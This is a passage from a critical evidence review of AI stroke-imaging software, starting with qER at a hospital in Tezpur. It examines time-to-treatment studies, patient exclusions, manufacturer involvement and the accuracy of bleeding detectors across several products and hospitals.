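The patients also differed. Sudden weakness was the reason for the scan in 40% of the earlier group and 58% of the later one. Doctors may recognise and treat stroke faster in a patient with sudden weakness than in one who is only dizzy, and the regression did not adjust for this difference. Some patients in both periods had been scanned elsewhere before their scan at Tezpur, so their doctors may have known the likely diagnosis before timing began.

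qER probably helped doctors treat some patients before the radiologist reported, but the faster radiologists could account for most of the fall in the median time to treatment. The data therefore don't support Chiramal's claim in the thesis that the reduction could be "substantially attributed to the software". A hospital that adopts qER would probably save less than 21.5 minutes per patient.

### The patients missing from the comparison

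Chiramal and colleagues began with 284 stroke patients and excluded 110 of them. The exclusions were much more common in the later period:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke patients identified | 99 | 185 |
| No treatment of the listed kinds on record | 15 | 67 |
| Treatment before the scan, or no time on record | 12 | 16 |
| Patients in the comparison | 72 | 102 |
| Share excluded | 27% | 45% |

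The difference comes mainly from patients with no recorded treatment, who made up 15% of stroke patients in the earlier period and 36% in the later one. Chiramal suggests that some of these patients came only for a scan while under treatment at another hospital, and that families took others home against medical advice immediately after the scan. Neither explains why the share more than doubled, but scan-only visits may have become more common as the pandemic eased, or record-keeping may have been poorer during busy months.

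If many of the missing patients were treated late, treatment in the later period would look faster than it was. One test is to count everyone without a recorded treatment as untreated. On that assumption, the share of patients treated within 30 minutes still rose, from 3% in the earlier period to 15% in the later one, but the share treated within 90 minutes fell slightly, from 46% to 41%. The assumption would understate the later figures if many of the missing patients came only for a scan. Chiramal and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out selection bias.

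### Which treatments came sooner

Nearly all the patients in the comparison received drugs other than a clot-dissolving one:

| Treatment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Antiplatelet drug | 36 (50%) | 55 (54%) |
| Mannitol | 35 (49%) | 42 (41%) |
| Thrombolysis | 1 (1%) | 5 (5%) |

Aspirin reduces the risk of another stroke but does not reopen the blocked artery. In the large trials that established its benefit, doctors could start it up to 48 hours after the first symptoms, so giving it 20 minutes earlier is unlikely to change a patient's recovery. The doctor still needs the scan to exclude bleeding before giving aspirin.

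Mannitol draws water out of the brain and lowers the pressure for a few hours. Minutes can matter when rising pressure is making a patient lose consciousness. Studies have not shown that early mannitol improves recovery for patients with bleeding in general, and Chiramal and colleagues do not report how many patients in the study were deteriorating. Recognizing bleeding earlier could have other benefits that the study did not measure, such as prompt control of blood pressure.

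Starting thrombolysis 21.5 minutes sooner would be worthwhile, because it would raise the odds of walking independently at discharge by about 6% at the rate given in the American guideline. The review *Thrombolysis for acute ischaemic stroke* describes similar savings from mobile stroke units, which are ambulances with stroke staff and their own diagnostic equipment. In a Berlin study, the median time from dispatch to thrombolysis was 50 minutes with such a unit and 70 minutes without one. Patients also had less disability at three months when a unit was available.

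In the Tezpur study, more patients with ischaemic stroke received thrombolysis after the software was introduced (5 of 60) than before (1 of 39). The study cannot show whether they received it sooner, because it does not report separate times for these patients. Even if it did, a comparison with only one patient at baseline would be meaningless.

Free alteplase is a likely reason for the increase. Chiramal notes that most patients at the hospital cannot afford the drug and that a study of a mobile stroke unit was paying for it in the later period. She therefore says the increase "could not be entirely attributed to the software". The paper reports the increase without mentioning the free drug, and concludes that the software made more patients eligible for urgent treatment.

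The mobile stroke unit was part of a larger programme from the Indian Council of Medical Research. The Week's *Care on wheels* (2026) reports that the programme's units in Assam received more than 2,300 emergency calls between 2021 and August 2024, and that the programme cut treatment time from nearly 24 hours to about two. As well as paying for the thrombolytic drug, the programme may have brought some patients to hospital early enough to receive it.

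De Sarkar (2026), in *Emergency Care Boost*, writes that the units had been running since 2019, but the equipment manufacturer's page, Schiller India's *The Mobile Stroke Unit*, gives the inauguration date as 28 September 2020. On either date, the ambulances were already in service during the baseline months, so the free alteplase is a better explanation for the increase than their arrival, although the ambulance service may also have grown in the meantime.

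### Accuracy at Tezpur

Chiramal and colleagues also compared qER's reports with the remote radiologists' for 864 scans from the two periods after installation. The last two columns give approximate numbers of scans, worked out from the published rates:

| Finding | Scans with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
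| Intracranial haemorrhage | 159 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 17 | 6 |
| Infarct | 206 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 33 | 125 |
| Mass effect | 106 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 15 | 55 |
| Midline shift | 80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 3 | 30 |

Alerts for bleeding were nearly always right, but about four in ten alerts for infarcts were wrong. Even a correct infarct alert could refer to an old infarct, because the definition included chronic damage.

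The negative predictive value for bleeding comes from scans done for any reason, including trauma in a quarter of cases, and only 18% of them showed bleeding. Among the stroke patients whose treatment times the study compared, 43% had bleeding. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the negative predictive value in that group would be about 92%, so roughly one in 13 patients with a negative result would have bleeding. The doctors at Tezpur had a radiologist's report to fall back on, so the study did not test what happens when doctors rely on the software alone to rule out bleeding.

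The thesis breaks the results down by type of bleed, using only the 531 patients from the last period. qER found 90% of bleeds within the brain tissue. It correctly identified only 4 of 18 subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull, and 4 of 9 subarachnoid bleeds, which spread over the brain's surface. With so few cases, the true rates could be much higher or lower. In some of these failures, the software detected bleeding but misclassified it, rather than passing the scan as clear. Its sensitivity for bleeding of any kind was 84% in the thesis.

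All these comparisons used one radiologist's report as the reference standard, although Chiramal and colleagues say that a panel of experts would have been better. Where the software and the radiologist disagreed, the radiologist may sometimes have been wrong. Two authors read the reports and recorded which findings each contained. They differed on 26 scans and resolved 17 by discussion, and a third author, a radiologist, reviewed the other nine.

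The comparison also lacks 124 scans whose radiology reports were lost. Night reports came through a separate program that did not feed into the hospital's electronic records. Staff had saved these reports on a hard drive that a power surge later corrupted. Night scans are therefore under-represented in the accuracy figures, although a doctor working alone at night may depend on the software most.

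### The manufacturer's part in the study

Qure.ai made the software and helped evaluate it. Several of the paper's authors worked for the company, and its press release, *AI Helps Doctors Treat Stroke Faster* (2024), says Qure.ai conducted the study in collaboration with the hospital. Chiramal's article in Gaon Connection, *Artificial intelligence is aiding doctors manage stroke patients in rural India*, describes her as a clinical advisor to the company for the previous five years. In her thesis, she thanks Dennis Robert, another of the paper's authors, as a member of the Qure.ai team.

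Chiramal and Robert decided which patients had acute stroke, extracted the findings from the radiology reports and carried out the statistical analyses. They worked independently, compared their results and consulted a hospital physician when they disagreed about a diagnosis. A nurse at the hospital collected the data. These steps reduce the risk of error, but they do not replace an analysis by people with no connection to the product. Treatment times require little judgement because they come from hospital records, but deciding which patients belong in the comparison requires more.

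In its press release, the company claimed more than the study showed. It said qER was 97% accurate in ruling out bleeds in suspected stroke cases, but the study's 97% negative predictive value comes from scans of all kinds, and the figure for stroke patients would be lower. The release also quotes the hospital's medical director, a co-author of the study, as saying that the software drastically improved patient outcomes. The study recorded deaths before discharge (5 of 72 patients before qER was introduced and 4 of 102 after), but there were too few to compare. It did not measure disability because, as Chiramal explains in the thesis, too much of the data on stroke severity and recovery was missing.

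Chiramal wrote in Gaon Connection that reporting time fell from more than 60 minutes to less than 5. Her article probably dates from 2021, because Qure.ai's *Managing Stroke using AI in rural India* (2021) summarises an article by her about what appears to be the same patient. The study later measured 16 minutes. The paper's description of the software also gives 4 to 5 minutes from imaging to alert, which matches the analysis time alone. A hospital with a slow connection should therefore ask a supplier how long it takes from the end of the scan to the alert on the doctor's phone.

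The thesis and the paper also differ in ways that affect how to read the results:

| | Thesis, 2023 | Paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 73 and 103 | 72 and 102 |
| Median time to treatment | 83 and 59 minutes | 80 and 58.5 minutes |
| Patients given thrombolysis | 1 and 7 | 1 and 5 |
| Scans in the accuracy comparison | 531 | 864 |
| Sensitivity for bleeding | 0.84 | 0.89 |
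| Positive predictive value for infarct | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The small differences in treatment times do not matter. The change in thrombolysis numbers matters more, because two patients are a large share of seven and neither document explains the change. The infarct figure probably fell because the paper used a stricter definition. The paper does not count general wear of the brain's small vessels as an infarct, and it reports only nine more infarcts than the thesis despite including 333 more scans. Scans on which the software marked this wear could have counted as correct alerts in the thesis and false alarms in the paper.

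### Later work in similar settings

Chiramal and colleagues contrast their result with a 10% reduction in reporting time at a hospital in Basel that had its own specialists. The two figures measure different steps in care, so they do not show that the software helps more where specialists are absent. Showing that would require further studies in hospitals like the one in Tezpur.

Recent work from other low-income settings has addressed different questions. In *Early Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke on Non-Contrast CT Scans*, Kateregga, Wanyana and colleagues (2026) developed a program to detect early ischaemic stroke using 1,000 plain CTs from Uganda's national referral hospital, half of them from stroke patients. They tested it on stored scans. Such a test can show whether a program recognises a stroke, but not whether a doctor treats the patient sooner. National referral hospitals also have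 more expertise available than rural ones, and three radiologists marked the scans for this project.

*Closing the stroke care gap* (2026), a report on a telemedicine programme in rural Nepal, cites the Tezpur stroke unit as evidence that non-specialist physicians can deliver stroke care by protocol after remote training. The programme connects local doctors with specialists through WhatsApp, which is cheap but has drawbacks for privacy and record-keeping and works only when a specialist answers.

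Chiramal and colleagues recommend larger randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries, along with interviews to find out how doctors use the software. One hospital could run a simple version by randomly choosing the weeks in which the alerts are on. The radiologists' speed, the price of alteplase and the number of patients would then be about the same in weeks with and without alerts. The trial would need to record when the doctor opened the alert, when the radiologist reported and when each drug was given, and to analyse thrombolysis separately from aspirin and mannitol.

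## Time to treatment where specialists or transfer networks are involved

At Tezpur, the median time from scan to treatment fell by 21.5 minutes, but few patients received thrombolysis and hardly any were transferred for thrombectomy. The other main studies of treatment times mostly concern thrombectomy, and they all come from hospitals that had stroke specialists on site or could reach them through a network. They show how much time software can save when a specialist is ready to act on its results. A hospital without a specialist might save less time, because nobody can act on the alert, or more, because scans there go unread for longer.

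The main comparisons are these:

| Scan the software reads | Place and product | Design and numbers | Who received the result | Interval | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CT only | Incheon, South Korea (Heuron ELVO) | Before and after; 84 and 48 patients | Emergency staff | Arrival to thrombectomy | 169 | 139 |
| Plain CT, CT angiography and perfusion | Western Sweden (Brainomix 360 Stroke) | Before and after; 970 thrombectomy patients | Radiologists and neurologists | Plain CT to puncture, referring hospitals | 120 | 99 |
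| Plain CT, CT angiography and perfusion | England (Brainomix 360 Stroke) | Patients with and without AI review; 747 transfers | Hospital stroke teams | Door-in-door-out | 192 | 128 |
| Plain CT, CT angiography and perfusion | Minnesota and Wisconsin (Brainomix 360 Stroke) | Before and after; 444 and 463 consultations | Remote neurologists | Telestroke call to thrombectomy | 156 | 157 |
| CT angiography | Houston (Viz LVO) | Randomised start dates; 243 patients | The whole stroke team | Arrival to puncture | 100 | 88 |
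| CT angiography | 17 US states (Viz.ai) | Hospitals with and without software; 14,116 consultations | Remote neurologists and thrombectomy specialists | Arrival to first contact with a thrombectomy specialist | 89.5 | 50 |

The Incheon figures are adjusted averages, the Swedish ones are adjusted medians and the rest are unadjusted medians. The intervals also start and end at different points, so a larger time saving in the table does not mean the product is better.

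### Patients who arrive directly at a thrombectomy centre

The Houston study is the only randomised trial in the table. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, introduced Viz LVO at four thrombectomy centres, one at a time, about six weeks apart. In this "stepped-wedge" design, researchers can compare hospitals that have the software with those still waiting for it, so they can separate its effect from a general improvement over time. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it needed longer to prepare its many trainees.

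All patients with a suspected stroke had CT angiography immediately after the plain CT. The trial included those who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts began and 103 after. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from arrival to puncture fell by 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). Almost all of the reduction came after the scan. After further adjustment for the passage of time, the estimate stayed at 11 minutes, but the interval widened to 0.5 to 22 minutes.

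Simple before-and-after studies of Viz LVO can't allow for improvement that would have happened without it. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, found that patients reached thrombectomy sooner after one centre introduced the software in July 2020. They compared 84 earlier patients with 138 later ones over four years that included the start of the pandemic. One author works for Viz.ai. Thrombectomy centres constantly try to shorten the time to thrombectomy because their certification depends on it, so there would probably have been some improvement over four years without any software.

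Heuron ELVO is the only product in the table that works from the plain CT alone. *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* (2025) describes its introduction at Gil Medical Center, a large stroke centre in Incheon. When the software detected a possible blocked artery, it sent an alarm to the emergency staff's phones within three minutes. The study compares 48 patients from 2022 and 2023 with 84 similar patients from 2020 and 2021, although its methods section gives 82 for the earlier group. All had a blockage in the internal carotid artery or the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, and none had come from another hospital.

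Thrombectomy began 30 minutes sooner after adjustment, but the confidence interval runs from 4 to 56 minutes, and the unadjusted difference was not statistically significant. The share of patients who had both thrombolysis and thrombectomy also fell, from 54% in the earlier group to 26% in the later group. Giving thrombolysis first may delay thrombectomy, and the analysis did not adjust for this. The earlier period was also in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have slowed care for all patients, although the researchers excluded those whose own infection delayed treatment.

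The alarm seems to have helped mainly by preventing long waits for a neurologist. The median time from scan to the neurologist's examination fell by 4 minutes, from 23 to 19, but the adjusted average fell by 16 minutes. The reverse happened at Tezpur, where the median fell much more but long waits persisted. Saving time in this way requires a neurologist to call, which the Incheon hospital had.

### Patients who have to be transferred

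*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, by Adrian Karlsson and colleagues, covers the year before western Sweden introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke and the two years after. Six hospitals in the region refer patients to a single thrombectomy centre in Gothenburg. For patients who arrived first at a referring hospital, the median time from plain CT to puncture fell from 120 minutes to 99. At the Gothenburg centre, the median was 36 minutes before the introduction and did not change significantly overall, though it fell by a few minutes during working hours.

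The region made no other major change to stroke care in those three years, which makes the software a more likely cause than in most before-and-after studies. It had already made the obvious improvements, with ambulance crews taking patients straight to the scanner and waiting there for 20 minutes in case of a transfer. But the study had no comparison group, and something the researchers did not record may have changed.

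*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference on weaker evidence. It uses national stroke registry data from 26 hospitals that introduced the same software. Among patients transferred for thrombectomy, the median door-in-door-out time was 128 minutes for the 536 whose scans doctors reviewed with AI and 192 minutes for the 211 whose scans they reviewed without it. After adjustment for age, severity and other recorded differences, the estimated gap was 91 minutes.

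These two groups were treated at the same hospitals in the same years, so doctors or local procedures determined who got the AI review. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and they would have had more reason to do so when they suspected a blocked artery. Patients with AI review had slightly more severe strokes and less disability beforehand, which made them better candidates for thrombectomy.

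The thrombolysis figures suggest that this selection was strong. Doctors gave thrombolysis to 17.7% of patients with AI review and 9.0% of those without. The software probably didn't cause that difference, because the hospitals' overall thrombolysis rate fell from 15.0% to 13.2% after they introduced it. The rate at other English hospitals fell too. Doctors probably used the software more often for patients they already expected to treat, and those patients would have left for the thrombectomy centre sooner anyway. The 64-minute gap therefore probably exaggerates the time the software saved.

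NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) describes the gap as a 64-minute reduction, which readers could take to mean that transfer times fell by an hour. It also reports that thrombectomy rates doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% of stroke patients at the 26 hospitals where the software was part of the study. The rate at the other 81 hospitals rose significantly less, from 1.6% to 2.6%, but 56 of them were also using stroke AI by the end, so this does not compare hospitals with AI to hospitals without it.

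Brainomix employed four of the English study's authors, including the corresponding author, although a separate evaluation body and independent clinicians carried out the analysis. NHS England had extended AI tools to all the country's stroke centres by summer 2024, before the results appeared, so studies there can no longer compare hospitals with and without the software.

A study from the American Midwest found no reduction in time to treatment. Smith, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Support Software for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, tested Brainomix 360 Stroke for three months at 17 mostly rural hospitals in the Mayo Clinic's telestroke network. The median time from the telestroke call to thrombectomy was 156 minutes before the software was introduced and 157 minutes after. The time to transfer rose from 97 minutes to 123, which could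 easily be due to chance. Only 37 patients in the two periods had a thrombectomy, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The way the network used the software also gave it little chance to save time. The rural hospitals usually called the neurologist before the scan, so the neurologist already knew about the patient when an alert arrived. The local emergency doctors did not have the software. Of 14 neurologists who answered a survey afterwards, 3 thought the software had sped up the decision to transfer, 5 thought it had not, and 6 had seen too few cases to judge. Five authors worked for the manufacturer, so a bias against the product is unlikely to explain the result.

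The largest comparison, published in 2024, covers 14,116 telestroke consultations at 166 American hospitals. The same group of remote neurologists saw patients at 76 hospitals with Viz.ai and 90 without it. At hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to first contact with a thrombectomy specialist was 64 minutes with the software and 97 minutes without it. The neurologists suspected a large vessel occlusion in only 689 of the consultations, so this result is less certain than it looks from the total.

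Hospitals with and without the software also differed in other ways. All the comprehensive stroke centres had it, and ambulances gave advance warning for 25% of patients at hospitals with the software and 18% at those without. Among hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy, the share was about the same with or without the software, so advance warning can't explain the 33-minute gap there. Hospitals that chose to buy stroke software may also have been quicker to order CT angiography, but nobody recorded when it was done.

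Earlier contact with a specialist does not necessarily lead to treatment. Among hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy, specialists accepted 36% of suspected cases from those with the software and 47% from those without it. Better images may have helped specialists turn down patients who would not have benefited from a transfer, or the software may have prompted more doubtful referrals. Specialists accepted 1.6% of all patients seen at the hospitals with the software and 1.8% at the others, so the earlier contact did not bring thrombectomy to a larger share of patients.

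### Why referring hospitals save more time

Staff at a referring hospital have to recognise the blocked artery, reach a specialist elsewhere, get a decision and arrange transport. *AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision* (Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues) examined these steps for 95 patients from five small Polish hospitals, each referring at most 12 patients a year. Patients spent a median of 104 minutes at the referring hospital (door-in-door-out time). The median wait between CT angiography and the decision on thrombectomy was 50 minutes, nearly half as long. In Gothenburg, doctors needed only 36 minutes to get from the scan to the procedure itself.

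Hospitals with longer delays also have more time to save. Karlsson and colleagues contrast their Gothenburg patients with those at an American thrombectomy centre where the average wait from arrival to puncture had been 207 minutes. The introduction of Viz LVO there coincided with a fall of 86 minutes, more than twice the scan-to-puncture time in Gothenburg. In northern California, UC Davis Health's *AI tech helps partner hospital reduce stroke-transfer time by half* (2024) reports that one referring hospital's average door-in-door-out time fell from 202 minutes in 2023 to 109 minutes after it introduced Viz.ai.

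Figures like the Californian one need caution, because a hospital is most likely to buy software and reorganise its stroke care after a bad year. Some improvement would then follow even if the software did nothing. The reorganisation may also contribute more to the improvement than the software does. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a study of 262 thrombectomy patients that found a more modest effect, with transfers becoming 37 minutes shorter from hospitals that had introduced Viz.ai. That study also compared patients before and after the software was introduced.

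Faster imaging might also save time if the ambulance that brought the patient is still there when doctors decide on a transfer. Karlsson and colleagues looked for this effect but did not find it. The share of ambulances that stayed during imaging fell in the last year of their study, while treatment times remained short. Dispatchers had relief vehicles on standby, which a poorer or more remote district may not have.

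### Long distances: the Alaska network

Alaska has the longest journeys of any network described here. In 2024, six of its hospitals joined four that already used RapidAI's stroke software, as part of a three-year project, according to RapidAI's *Six new Alaska hospitals implement deep clinical AI* (2024). NeurologyLive's *Widen the Window, Close the Gap* attributes the partnership to the success of the first four. In December 2026, the University of Cincinnati said that using AI during the journey to hospital had reduced the network's time to treatment, but it gave no figures.

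A patient in a remote part of the state can take several hours to reach one of its few thrombectomy specialists. If the journey takes four hours, getting the scan read 20 minutes sooner saves only 8% of that time, and only if an aircraft is ready. Deciding correctly whether to fly the patient matters far more. The neurologist Joseph Broderick describes imaging as important for deciding "who to send and why to send". An unnecessary flight takes a patient far from home and may leave the next one without an aircraft. If a blockage is missed, the patient can lose the chance of thrombectomy.

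### AI reading and image sharing

All the products in the table analyse the scan and send the images to doctors' phones, so a specialist at home can see them within minutes. Most also let the team exchange messages about the patient. A doctor can benefit from the image sharing and messaging even if the AI's reading is wrong or nobody looks at it.

In the Houston trial, each hospital started using the alerts, the phone images and the messaging on the same day, so the 11-minute saving is the effect of the whole package. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that a shared conversation let teams prepare at the same time instead of one after another. They also think that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see the alert and how much time had passed since. In an earlier study they cite, a hospital treated patients faster after it began reporting thrombolysis times to staff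 by pager, without AI.

Image sharing is even more likely to explain part of the gap in the large telestroke comparison. At hospitals without the software, a technician had to prepare the angiography images by hand and send them to the hospital's viewing system, whereas the software usually got them to the neurologist's phone within four minutes. A confirmed message in the app also counted as the first contact with the thrombectomy specialist, so messaging could directly shorten the measured time.

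The Swedish hospitals did not use the messaging function or the option to flag candidates for thrombectomy, so neither can explain their results. The software automatically produced perfusion maps, which radiologists had previously made by hand. At referring hospitals, the maps were ready about 3 minutes sooner, at 6 minutes after the plain CT instead of 9. Most of the 21-minute saving must have come later, while doctors were deciding on treatment and arranging the transfer. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that specialists needed fewer calls because they could open the images and maps themselves. The AI may also have helped by confirming a blockage the radiologist was unsure about or finding one the radiologist had missed.

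None of these studies compared image sharing alone with image sharing plus AI. A trial could do so by giving every hospital the phone viewer and turning on the AI alerts at only some of them. Until someone runs one, a hospital that cannot send scans to a specialist, like the five in Poland, should consider a secure image link as a cheaper alternative to stroke AI. The link is useful only if someone qualified is available to look at the images. Where nobody is, only the AI reading can help, and these studies do not show how much time it saves by itself.

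### Decisions that depend on the plain CT

Four of the studies also measured the time to thrombolysis, which needs only the plain CT, and the differences were small:

| Place | Measured from | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incheon | Arrival | 61 | 52 |
| Houston | Arrival | 30 | 28 |
| US telestroke hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy | Arrival | 44 | 42 |
| Minnesota and Wisconsin | Telestroke call | 47 | 41 |

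None of these differences was statistically significant, but they all point in the same direction, so patients may really be treated a few minutes sooner. At the rate in the American guideline, treatment 4 minutes sooner would raise a patient's odds of walking independently at discharge by about 1%.

The small effect is understandable because in most of these places a neurologist or radiologist was already waiting for the plain CT and could rule out bleeding almost immediately. Software that reads CT angiography also produces its result too late to help, as in western Sweden, where staff gave the drug before or during the later scans. At Tezpur, by contrast, the median radiology report came 47 minutes after the scan, so a reliable early reading could save much more time. The results from well-staffed hospitals neither confirm nor rule out this larger saving.

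Some hospitals use AI on the plain CT to alert radiologists to possible bleeding, so that they read those scans first. Chiramal and colleagues compared their results with those of a hospital in Basel, where such a system cut reporting time from 70 minutes to 63. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports that radiologists using another product, Aidoc, opened scans with suspected bleeding sooner. The improvement was statistically significant for inpatients and outpatients, but not for emergency patients, the group that includes most new strokes.

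Radiologists usually read emergency scans first, so an alert can move these scans only a little further up the queue. Outpatient scans can wait much longer, and the Aidoc study cites an earlier system that cut the time to diagnosis of new bleeding in outpatients by 96%. A small hospital that relies on teleradiology should therefore find out how long its scans wait before a radiologist opens them. If that wait is long, an alert to the remote radiologist could be as useful as one to the bedside doctor.

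### Recovery after faster treatment

Patients in these studies did not clearly recover better. In western Sweden, 46% of those with a recorded outcome were independent, or as able as before the stroke, at 90 days, and the periods did not differ significantly. In Houston, the share who were independent at 90 days rose from 32% to 42%, but with so few patients the true effect could have been a large benefit or a substantial harm. The Incheon patients improved more on the NIHSS by discharge. At three months, 40% had little or no disability, compared with 26% in the earlier group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

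Deaths in the Houston trial fell from 31% to 13%, a surprisingly large drop for a saving of 11 minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, but they note that the later group had fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds after treatment, though neither difference was statistically significant. Chance and differences between the patients are more plausible causes than the software.

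In England, 47.1% of patients with AI review were independent when they left hospital, compared with 45.6% of those without, and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. The small difference in independence remained after adjustment, but it could reflect which patients doctors chose for AI review. Six-month disability scores would have been more informative, but only 22.6% of patients had one, too few for the researchers to use.

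Studies of this size could miss a real benefit from faster treatment. In the pooled thrombectomy trials, between 3 and 6 hours, about one fewer patient in 100 benefited for every 20 minutes of delay. If the 21 minutes saved in Sweden raised the share of patients with a good recovery from 46% to 47%, a study would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Swedish study had 970 patients in total.

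The patients chosen for thrombectomy may also be less sensitive to delay than average. Swedish doctors used perfusion imaging to select them, and a patient who still has brain tissue to save after a long transfer probably has a slowly progressing stroke. Patients whose tissue dies quickly would gain most from faster treatment, but many of them become ineligible before they reach the centre and so are not included in the figures.

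The Swedish, Houston and Incheon studies included only patients who received treatment. They leave out people whose blocked artery nobody found, with or without AI, and people transferred needlessly after a false alarm. They also can't show the benefit to a patient who gets a thrombectomy only because the software found the clot. Such patients join the later group, and if they are harder to treat, they can lower its average recovery even though they are better off. In Sweden, thrombectomies rose from 294 in the first year with the software to 378 in the second, but Karlsson and colleagues could not determine whether the software was responsible.

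Finding more patients to treat could do more good than treating the same patients slightly sooner. If the software caused all of the extra rise in thrombectomy at the 26 English hospitals, it led to about 9 more procedures per 1,000 stroke patients. If one in three of those patients benefited, as in the best trial results, about 3 people per 1,000 would be less disabled. Treating all 46 thrombectomy patients per 1,000 at those hospitals 20 minutes sooner would help about 0.5 people per 1,000.

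## Ruling out bleeding: accuracy and missed cases

The most dangerous error with this software occurs when it and the doctor both miss an intracranial haemorrhage and the patient receives thrombolysis. An antiplatelet drug such as aspirin is less dangerous in that situation and can usually wait for the radiologist's report. Thrombolysis often can't wait, so a hospital needs to know how many bleeds its software misses and how many of those its doctors would also miss.

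### How many bleeds the products find

These are the main recent evaluations of bleeding detectors on plain CT:

| Place | Product | Scans (with bleeding) | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Aidoc | 3,902 (176) | Two routine readings; expert review of positive or disputed scans | 90% | 99% |
| Stockholm | Unnamed product A | Same scans | Same | 61% | 97% |
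| Stockholm | Unnamed product B | Same scans | Same | 64% | 97% |
| Geneva | Aidoc | 2,153 (331) | Senior radiologist's final report | 84% | 94% |
| 44 UK hospitals | qER | 1,315 (112) | One auditing radiologist per scan | 86% | 94% |
| Seoul | Four Korean products | 436 (52) | Three neuroradiologists | 85% to 92% | 91% to nearly 100% |
| Esbjerg, Denmark | Rapid ICH, version 1.0 | 844 (63) | Two neuroradiologists | 87% | 74% |
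| Moscow | Three Russian products | 3,409 (1,101) | Two expert radiologists | 93% to 97% | 75% to 92% |
| Würzburg, Germany | Siemens prototype | 2,960 (314) | Radiology report; second look at disagreements | 94% | 96% |
| Singapore | iScreen | 3,475 (not reported) | Not reported | 93% | Not reported |

All of these hospitals had radiologists available, on site or remotely, so the figures measure the software's accuracy but not its safety when a non-specialist clinician has to act on the result.

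The Stockholm study, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), is the most useful to a buyer because it ran competing products on the same scans. It used each manufacturer's standard threshold. All three products had European and US clearance and were in clinical use, yet two of them missed more than a third of the bleeds. Their manufacturers asked to remain anonymous, so a hospital cannot tell from the paper whether it owns one of them. The true sensitivities may be lower than reported for all three products, because experts re-examined a scan only if a radiologist or a program had marked it as positive or uncertain. A bleed that the radiologist and all three programs missed was therefore counted as a correct negative.

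Results for a single product also vary between hospitals. Aidoc detected 90% of bleeds in Stockholm but 84% in Geneva, where the radiologists did not see its results. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, the Geneva study by Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), lists five earlier studies of the same software, with sensitivities from 68% to 92%. The highest figure comes from a 2021 failure analysis by Voter and colleagues, who found that small bleeds and those in awkward positions were the hardest to detect.

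Some of the variation comes from software updates. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.0 of Rapid ICH on Danish scans from 2021. The software wrongly flagged 203 of 781 scans without bleeding, a specificity of 74%. They cite two studies of version 3.0 that found a specificity of 99.5%, although in one of them half the scans showed bleeding.

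*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of Siemens' program in Würzburg on the same 996 scans. The old version found 80 of the 103 bleeds and the new one found 91, but false alarms doubled from 22 to 44. An accuracy figure applies only to the version tested, so a hospital should ask for new figures after each update.

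Yap's press report gives iScreen's sensitivity as 93.1%, which means the software missed 6.9% of bleeds. The report mistakenly describes that 6.9% as false positives. If about 10% of the 3,475 scans showed bleeding, the usual share at the hospital, iScreen missed bleeding in about 24 patients.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 51 studies. US-approved products had an average sensitivity of 90.7%, with a 95% prediction interval (the estimated range for a new study's result) of 66% to 98%. A hospital that installs an approved product could therefore get a sensitivity almost anywhere between those of the weak products in Stockholm and the best ones in Moscow. For all 51 studies together, the average sensitivity is given as 94.5% in the abstract but 92.8% in a table.

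Direct comparisons with radiologists in training do not support the conclusion of Alexopoulos and colleagues that the algorithms are as accurate as experienced clinicians. In Geneva, trainees found 96% of bleeds and Aidoc found 84%. In Esbjerg, one first-year trainee found 95% and Rapid ICH found 87%. In Stockholm, the first reader, usually a trainee, found 86% and a product found slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance. Doctors without radiology training may well miss more bleeds than these trainees did, but none of the three studies tested them.

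The evidence is also uneven. A 2026 systematic review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, rated the certainty of the evidence as low because of how studies selected patients and because their results varied. AuntMinnieEurope's *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases* describes a search that found 19 published papers on a group of commercial products. Eleven were about the same product, and two products had no papers.

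### Small, thin and old bleeds

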